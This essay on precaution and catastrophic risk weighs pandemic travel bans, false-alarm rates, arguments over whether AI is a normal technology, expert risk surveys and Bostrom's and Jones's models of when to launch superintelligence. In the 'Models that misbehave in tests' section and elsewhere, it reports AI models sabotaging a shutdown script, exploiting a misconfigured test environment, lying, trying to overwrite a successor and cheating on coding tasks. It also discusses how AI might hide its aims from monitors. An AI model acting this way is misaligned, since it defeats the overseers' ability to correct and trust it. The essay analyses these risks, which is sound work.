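Three writers on ruin, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taleb, warned about the new coronavirus early enough for others to act. They released *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens* on 26 January 2020, when the world had about 2,000 confirmed cases. They argued that modern travel makes the size of epidemics extremely fat-tailed, that early estimates of how fast the virus spread were probably too low, and that contact tracing would soon become impossible. They wanted governments to cut travel and other contact drastically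 while the outbreak was small, without waiting for better data. Four days later, the World Health Organization declared an emergency but advised against travel restrictions.

They were right about the danger. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in its first two years. The evidence on travel limits is mixed. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) modeled the closing of Wuhan and found that it delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, but reduced cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also calculated that even a 90% cut in travel to and from China would do little unless people also spread the virus less within their own communities. A Cochrane review of 62 studies (2021) found that border measures may have helped, but most of the studies were models and the evidence was weak.

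Limits worked best where they were nearly complete. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020, locked down, and eliminated the virus for long periods. Most people there were vaccinated before it spread widely, and the country had hardly any excess deaths over the whole pandemic. The United States restricted travel from China in early February but not from Europe until mid-March, and by then travelers from Europe had started much of New York's outbreak. No large group of countries followed the note's advice in January, and the virus had already reached several countries by then, so nobody knows whether following it would have stopped the pandemic.

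The note was good advice, but it didn't need the ruin argument. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, and a 10% chance that halting international travel for two months would prevent it. The halt would save 100,000 lives on average. International tourists spent about $1.5 trillion a year before the pandemic, so losing two months of that spending would cost roughly $250 billion, or $2.5 million per life saved. American regulators often spend more than that. The virus also killed fewer than one in 100 of the people it infected, so it was never close to ending humanity.

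Hindsight also makes the note look better than it should. AIER, an American free-market think tank, makes this complaint about Michael Lewis's books, whose heroes are people whose unusual forecasts came true. Most people who predict disaster are wrong, and writers forget them. In 1976, President Ford's experts also acted on a few early cases of a new virus and thought it better to be safe than sorry.

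### How many false alarms would be too many?

These records can show whether regulators tend to be too slow, and how many people a particular precaution killed. They show much less about ruin, because almost every case involves harm that stayed local or that people could recover from. Manson says that even the "irreversible" damage in Steel's historical argument is damage that takes a long time to repair. A list of past mistakes also can't include a failure to prevent human extinction, since no one would survive to record it.

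Successful precautions are hard to recognize too. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, but others pointed out that countries that had spent much less also had few problems.

A high rate of false alarms wouldn't settle the matter either. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, compares regulation to a medical test. Greiner, of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, imagines an assessment that catches 99% of real risks and correctly clears 80% of harmless products. If *P* is the share of products that are really dangerous, the share of alarms that are false is:

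0.2 × (1 − *P*) / (0.99 × *P* + 0.2 × (1 − *P*))

| Share of products that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% |

Technologies that could end humanity are presumably very rare, so nearly every alarm about ruin would be false, even with a fairly good test. The rule could still be worth having. Suppose each false alarm causes 5,000 deaths, roughly as many as Japan's shutdown did, and each correct one saves 8 billion lives. With Greiner's test, the rule would save lives on average if more than about one technology in 8 million would otherwise cause extinction. People haven't invented nearly enough technologies for the historical record to show whether the true share is that high.

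## Is AI different from earlier technologies that were feared?

Skeptics about the danger of AI often treat humanity's survival of every technology so far as their best evidence. They argue that many past predictions of technological doom were wrong, so the current ones probably are too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things people expected to end civilization, and finds that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds supply. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron recalls the automation panic of the 1960s, when people feared mass unemployment but living standards rose instead. He allows that this time could be different, but writes that "we would bet against it".

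This inference has some force, since anyone who has heard many false alarms should be slower to believe the next one. Its strength depends on which earlier alarms resemble the one about AI.

### Which earlier fears should count?

Many of the fears usually cited as examples were not fears of ruin. Victorian newspapers reported that train journeys drove passengers mad. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the fear of losing jobs to machines, which goes back to the Luddites. The failure of those predictions of job losses is a reason to doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment, but it is little evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

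Recombinant DNA is a better example for skeptics. In 1974, biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments, in case a modified bacterium spread disease. Around 140 people met at Asilomar, California, the next year and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. Later experiments suggested that the danger was small. Bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus, for instance, were much less infectious than the virus itself. Governments relaxed the rules, and drug companies now use the technique to make insulin.

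Like the warning about AI, that warning came from leading experts and concerned something that could copy itself. But the biologists could study the danger in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not detect that they were in an experiment.

Nuclear weapons are a worse example for skeptics, although Palladium includes them. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but there have been several near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1950, the world would still have had about a 47% chance of avoiding one until now, so the lack of a nuclear war doesn't show that it was foolish to predict one.

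Survivorship also distorts the count. If there have been a hundred major inventions since farming began and none caused extinction, the method used for modified crops puts the average chance of extinction from an invention below about 3%. But as with nature's track record, anyone alive to count will find no extinctions, whether the average risk was 3% or 0.003%. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record because of this. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence, because people survive to count them.

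The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the fullest case for treating AI like electricity or the internet. They don't rely on a base rate for extinction, and they reject numerical estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe partly because they think no useful comparison class exists. They expect familiar patterns, such as slow adoption, to hold for AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is reasonable, because many technologies have spread slowly, but without a base rate for extinction, their reassurance about it has to come from how AI works and how people use it.

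### Does uncertainty favor going ahead?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people argue themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed society would function. He still supports AI safety research and has funded some.

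The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. In his example, if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want wouldn't show that the chance of an attack was 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely.

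Alexander also offers a rival base rate. He says that about a dozen times, one humanlike species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species wiped out the old. This history is doubtful, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have coexisted in the same part of Africa for hundreds of thousands of years. But the example does show how much the base rate depends on which cases AI is compared with.

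Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He also says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But that treats the statement being true and being false as equally likely, which is the kind of counting he rejects in the starship example. Ignorance justifies neither a probability near zero nor a high one.

Cowen's better argument is that we can't preserve the status quo. He thinks the long calm in technology and world politics is ending anyway, that China might build advanced AI if America doesn't, and that AI could reduce other existential risks. These are serious points about the danger of holding back, but they are predictions. He also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, so he isn't really agnostic about its effects.

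### Goals of its own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in Reason, objects that they support this extraordinary claim with thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. Much of their case is about how AI differs from earlier inventions.

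One difference from the printing press is that an AI system can pursue goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could end up with any goals that happened to produce good performance. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

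Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch an AI system's dangerous goals in the ordinary course of business. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also cite a program that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by circling without finishing the race. They think such a system would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

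The filter probably works for faults that make a product useless, but companies may tolerate faults in a product that is still worth using. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems. Programmers kept using Claude. Cheating on a task is much less serious than pursuing a secret goal, but it is the kind of misbehavior that early tests are supposed to eliminate.

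### Resistance to correction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain why an AI might resist its makers. An AI can't achieve its goal once somebody switches it off or changes the goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to acquire resources. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who hold this view generally think that switching on a superintelligence would be irreversible unless its developers had first solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what they intend.

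Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control an AI without relying on its goals. They can give it access only to what it needs, stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and use simpler, more reliable programs to watch it. Developers can also look for deception by examining its internal workings. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say controlling AI without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

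Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They treat this as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help people detect deception. People who fear superintelligence reply that it could hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Tests have caught some deception in today's models, but those results don't show how much the tests missed.

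Some critics say people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises not building one. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues think people have real chances to act before superintelligence exists, but they don't expect much from the chances afterward. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably earn money and recruit helpers. Because this argument relies on a definition, critics can still doubt that anyone will build a system that meets it.

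They also examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as biased software. They find little evidence for it, since politicians have kept passing laws about those harms. Even if the complaint were true, it wouldn't show that the danger of extinction was small.

### Abilities beyond human ones

People can usually outthink whatever is threatening them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose this advantage to AI, because nothing suggests that the human brain is the best possible thinker, and computer chips are much faster than nerve cells.

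Narayanan and Kapoor think this misunderstands where human power comes from. Modern people can do far more than their distant ancestors because they have better tools, and AI is another tool. So they think AI should be compared with people who use AI. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, argues that some of these predictions have failed or soon will.

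Chess is an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that, because computers calculate so much faster than people, someone working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If the same becomes true in other fields, people who use AI will have its abilities only as long as it does what they want.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They don't expect this to give AI dangerous power, even if AI improves itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the software. A better program still needs permission to use a bank account, and drug trials still take time. This argument is strong against a sudden takeover but weaker against a gradual one, in which companies remove the limits one by one because each removal saves money.

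### Copying and spreading

A nuclear reactor takes years to build, but anyone with the files and enough computers can copy an AI model in minutes. Every copy has the same faults, just as the corn plants killed by a single fungus in 1970 shared the same weakness.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having a technology and using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Leaving aside military AI, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power stations, because the damage falls mainly on the country that allowed them, which gives its government a reason to be careful.

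*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) concedes that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. It also says that governments could limit nuclear weapons because bombs require enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable bottleneck and rivals can match the leading systems within months. It concludes that restrictions would soon fail, and that governments should invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find security flaws. Resilience may be good policy, but the lack of a bottleneck also means that AI is harder to contain than the atomic bomb. And as with Wildavsky's version, resilience here works only if enough of society survives to recover.

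Taleb and colleagues' 2014 paper applies its criteria to crops and nuclear energy, not AI. Software that runs worldwide would seem to count as systemic exposure, but so would the internet, which they accept.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares think the greatest difficulty is that people have to learn from AI systems too weak to defeat them, and then succeed on the first try with one that could. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, compares this to space travel. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so engineers could fix faults after launch. In 1982, an update meant to help its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

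Repairs at a distance sometimes work. In 2024, engineers restored Voyager 1 from about 15 billion miles away by moving code from a failed memory chip to other parts of its memory. The essay argues that a way of correcting mistakes can itself fail, and that plans should allow for this.

The essay also uses the example of France in 1940 to answer the objection that people will get many tries because AI will arrive gradually. France had years to prepare for a German invasion, and its soldiers fought many battles, but it had only one chance to win the campaign. By the time it learned that German tanks could get through the Ardennes, it was too late to extend its fortifications.

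Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI developers can test their systems in stages. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies expanded their use only as the cars proved safe. The disagreement is about whether good behavior by a weaker system predicts good behavior by a stronger one. It probably does for a car's braking, but it might not for a system that behaves well only because it would otherwise be caught.

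Some critics say that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so people should address those failings. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent a good deal of harm. But if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the claim is true of any technology and gives no guidance about AI. They add that if superintelligence is an existential threat, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

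A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they haven't settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last may matter most to whether AI is different from earlier technologies. If developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems how stronger ones will fail, they will have had some practice before they build a superhuman one.

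### What do experts estimate?

In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues answered questions in 2023. About 15% of those contacted took part. Different groups got different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

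| Cause and period | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% |

The last answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The estimates therefore depend partly on wording. The question also covers disempowerment that people might survive, so 5% isn't an estimate of extinction alone.

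A 2022 forecasting tournament covered a narrower question, the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among experts on AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. Several months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

People often report survey figures on AI risk carelessly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle obliges governments to regulate AI. It says that over a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these same researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. But the two results come from different surveys, and the first asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The choice of sample also matters. *Making AI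 Inevitable* (2025) notes that in an older survey used by Nick Bostrom, about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the survey.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust any of these numbers. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled it out. But astronomers took that 2% seriously, and they could measure the asteroid's path from a safe distance, whereas nobody can yet observe a superintelligence.

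### Models that misbehave in tests

AI models have sometimes done things in tests that their developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the o1 model had to break into another program and find a secret piece of text. A bug kept that program from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured part of the testing system, and used it to start the program with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement also mentions a later version of o1 that lied and tried to overwrite its successor.

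Palisade Research (2025) tested resistance to correction more directly in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems, warned it that the computer might shut down before it finished, and told it to allow the shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working.

These incidents support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because o3 sometimes kept working on a task after people had told it to allow a shutdown. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on ordinary controls, since o1 couldn't have taken its shortcut if engineers had configured the testing system correctly, and o3 couldn't have changed the shutdown script if it had lacked permission to edit it. But both models were working on tasks that people had given them, and neither showed that it could defeat a society trying to stop it.

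Incidents like these are likely whether or not AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, so they should change people's estimates only modestly. Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate and thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Her new estimate should be:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

Since none of these incidents led to disaster, skeptics may add them to the list of false alarms. A 2024 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast answers this with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, and the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor may be wrong many times before being right, and by then the patient will have stopped listening. The comparison is fair as long as the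 dose is rising, as AI capabilities are. But a doctor who gives the same warning at every dose doesn't help the patient find the dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that clear warnings are unlikely. If so, people could build a dangerous AI without noticing, but a long run of safe AIs could never count against their theory either.

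## Could delaying superintelligence cost more lives than it saves?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the fullest case that refusing to build advanced AI is also a grave risk. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons that without superintelligence, everyone alive today will still die, most within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them.

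Writers who fear AI often compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. His patient can expect to live only a few more months because her small daily risk of death adds up. The operation might kill her at once, but if it works she gains many healthy years. Unlike a healthy person offered Russian roulette, she might sensibly accept a large risk, or wait a while if a better surgeon is on the way.

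The paper counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. That surprised many readers, because Bostrom's earlier work did a lot to persuade people that future generations matter enormously.

### Why the limit is 97%

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so they would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

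(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even a 95% chance of extinction falls within the limit, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 people would otherwise live. The limit depends heavily on how much the medicine achieves. If it let people live only 60 more years, the limit would drop to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be about 67%.

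### How long to wait

Launching now or never are not the only choices, since safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. People have a yearly chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest average life is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

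If this comes out negative, the model recommends launching immediately.

Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by five percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived the launch, which offsets about 1.25 points of the gain. Waiting is still clearly worthwhile. By the time the risk has fallen to 19%, the gain and the loss are both about two points, and under the model it is time to launch.

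| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | 17 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who reran the model found the mistake, and the formula agrees with the reader.)

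In the model, both very fast and very slow progress in reducing risk favor an early launch. If research removes 99% of the risk each year, a 50% danger falls to about half a percent within a year, and waiting longer gains little. If research removes only 1% a year, a year's wait lowers the risk by half a percentage point but does harm equivalent to more than a full point, so the best choice is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of extinction. Waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

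The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths annually in a population of 8 billion, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Most people now alive won't die for decades. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula would mean waiting until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%, although that threshold would rise as today's population aged. As a rough guide, a year's delay saves more of the people now alive than die during it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

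### Discounting and late pauses

People often care less about benefits in the distant future. If they discount each year by 3%, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years at full value, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the simple model then drops from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also makes it best to wait longer in many cases. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% safety progress a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good, launching now is best again, because impatient people also dislike waiting for a better life.

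Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This adjustment adds a year or two to many of the waits but doesn't change the general pattern.

Bostrom's most detailed models divide the wait into two stages, before and after developers have a system capable of superintelligence. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system itself. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research removes 5% of it a year until then. For the first few months after the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year, and for the next year at 25%. The best plan in this scenario is to pause for about 16 months before launching.

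These rates are assumptions, and the motto depends on them. If an advanced system could tell when it was being tested and behave well only then, studying it might reduce the risk much less than he supposes.

He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A short pause might also become permanent, because people would postpone the launch each time its date arrived. He thinks a voluntary pause by a leading developer has fewer of these problems, though it can last only as long as the developer's lead, which he puts at a few months. He says his models do not, by themselves, support any particular policy.

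### Leaving out future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a way to deny responsibility. According to Häggström, readers will take Bostrom's paper as advice to hurry, and when they object, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are also responsible for which question they study first, especially if there may be no time for a second.

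Bostrom debated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with readers in the comments under the version posted on the forum LessWrong. He told one critic that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated ethics, so its implications are worth knowing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a remote chance of living forever. In their exchange, Bostrom said that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

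Another reader defended the restriction with evidence about what people care about. Birth rates are falling around the world, and in a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked most directly. Habryka thought that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. That seems right, and even a little concern for future people changes the results a lot.

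The reader who found the error in the table also tested what would happen if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and by the formula the chance of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Every launch in Bostrom's table came at least four years later.

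Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that for someone who counts future generations fully, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He planned to include that perspective in the new paper but left it for later work, which he says might never appear.

### Would the medicine work, and for whom?

The models also assume that superintelligence is the main hope for a much longer life. One forum reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to slow aging in the next few decades. He does calculate that, in a scenario where the system already exists and the risk is 80%, the best pause grows from about six years to 18 if medicine first lowers death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. He told readers that research on aging has been slow, but that weaker AI might speed it up.

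Others asked why Bostrom ignores cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay could still benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone has signed up.

Another reader pointed out that the models contain no outcome worse than death. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years would make that worse. In the models, everyone also gets the new medicine. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest lived 40 years as before, most people would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the simple limit would fall from 97% to 77%.

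### Who is the patient?

Häggström thinks the developers of superintelligence need something like the world's consent, as a surgeon needs the patient's. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he would settle for a solid majority. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He doesn't expect an ordinary person to accept even a 1% chance of human extinction in 2030 in order to live to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%.

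Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a related complaint on the forum that the paper leaves the decision to a planner who adds up years of healthy life, and ignores other things people want, such as the world's survival. Bostrom replied that analyzing the risks of surgery can help a patient even though she makes the final decision. He added that the real decision about AI will probably not come from a fair process.

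The comparison with surgery is also difficult because people would want different launch dates, but one decision applies to everyone. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. An 80-year-old with cancer might accept a 19% risk, while a healthy ten-year-old with 70 years to lose would be better off postponing. In a hospital, the older patient could have the operation while the child waited. Bostrom adds that if society gave extra weight to the people who are worst off, the best launch date would probably be earlier.

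### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The first model in economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) considers AI's benefits to income, not health. In it, AI makes people 10% richer for every year they use it, but each year also brings a 1% chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so the risk costs them the equivalent of 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so they should use the AI. But people value life more relative to money as they get richer, and they should stop once they value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year.

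When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income is equally good, people should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra money loses value faster, so that wealth can improve life only up to a limit, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never start.

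His second model has a single chance of extinction when people first use the AI. It also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| How fast extra money loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Quickly | 4.9% | 29% |
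| Very quickly | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the bottom row, even infinite wealth would justify only a 2.6% risk. Longer lives justify a far greater risk, because the gain and the danger are both measured in lives. In a later talk, Jones (2025) said that each person dies of either cancer or AI, and only the total risk matters.

His results partly support Bostrom's, since he and Bostrom both find that a chance of much longer life can justify a large gamble. But they also show that economic growth adds little to the case for taking it. Someone who doubts that AI will transform medicine, and who doesn't think wealth can make life endlessly better, should accept a risk of at most a few percent.

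In Jones's model, counting future generations doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk toward zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this calculation compares using AI now with never using it. If a delay could make AI safer, later generations could have the longer lives at a lower risk, and Jones agrees that waiting may then be best.

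Jones also points out a limitation that Bostrom's models share. The calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. The ruin argument depends on extinction being worse, and many people feel that it is. Jones says this view could justify lower limits.

### Are ordinary deaths ruin?

Death is an absorbing barrier for the person who dies, but Taleb and colleagues apply the idea of ruin to whole systems. They describe a human life as "bounded in duration" and its end as a normal part of how societies work. Their aim is to make the systems people belong to last as long as possible. About 62 million people die each year and about 130 million are born, so humanity can continue indefinitely at the present death rate. By this standard, ordinary deaths are not ruin, however many there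 are.

Taleb and colleagues also use a comparison with surgery. They warn that someone who mistakes a local harm for ruin and overreacts is like a patient who has a dangerous operation to remove a benign growth. Aging isn't benign for individuals, because it kills them, but it doesn't threaten the species. Whether Bostrom's operation makes sense therefore depends on whether the patient is each person now alive or humanity as a whole.

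If the patient is humanity, the paper doesn't show that ruin-specific precaution forbids both options. Delay leads to deaths but not to ruin, so the rule clearly recommends delay. Its defenders must instead justify how many lives it would sacrifice. If superintelligence had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and could prevent most deaths, the rule would still forbid it. That could mean tens of millions of preventable deaths a year to avoid a risk equivalent to eight expected deaths.

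The two sides are symmetrical only if delay also threatens extinction. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that it might, because superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and postponing it leaves them exposed for longer. He concludes that delay probably lowers the total risk if AI is much more dangerous than everything else combined, and raises it if the other dangers are greater. Bostrom also expects the other dangers to grow as technology advances.

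His formula can show how much this matters. Replace the chance that a person dies each year with the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and assume that a successful superintelligence would remove that danger. If research still removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the results are:

| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Highest AI risk worth accepting | Wait if the AI risk starts at 50% |
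|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |

At 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about four times as long as Bostrom's model recommends for people alive today. Nearly all of the difference comes from no longer counting ordinary deaths.

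## What drastic measures can the fear of ruin justify?

Anyone who decides that delaying superintelligence is worth the lives lost to the delay must also decide how to make other people wait. A company that stops on its own mostly gives its rivals a lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more forceful approach in March 2023, and people have argued about one sentence of his proposal ever since.

### The airstrike article

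The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks, had just published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. Writing in TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

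He wrote that if a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, and to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more to them than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

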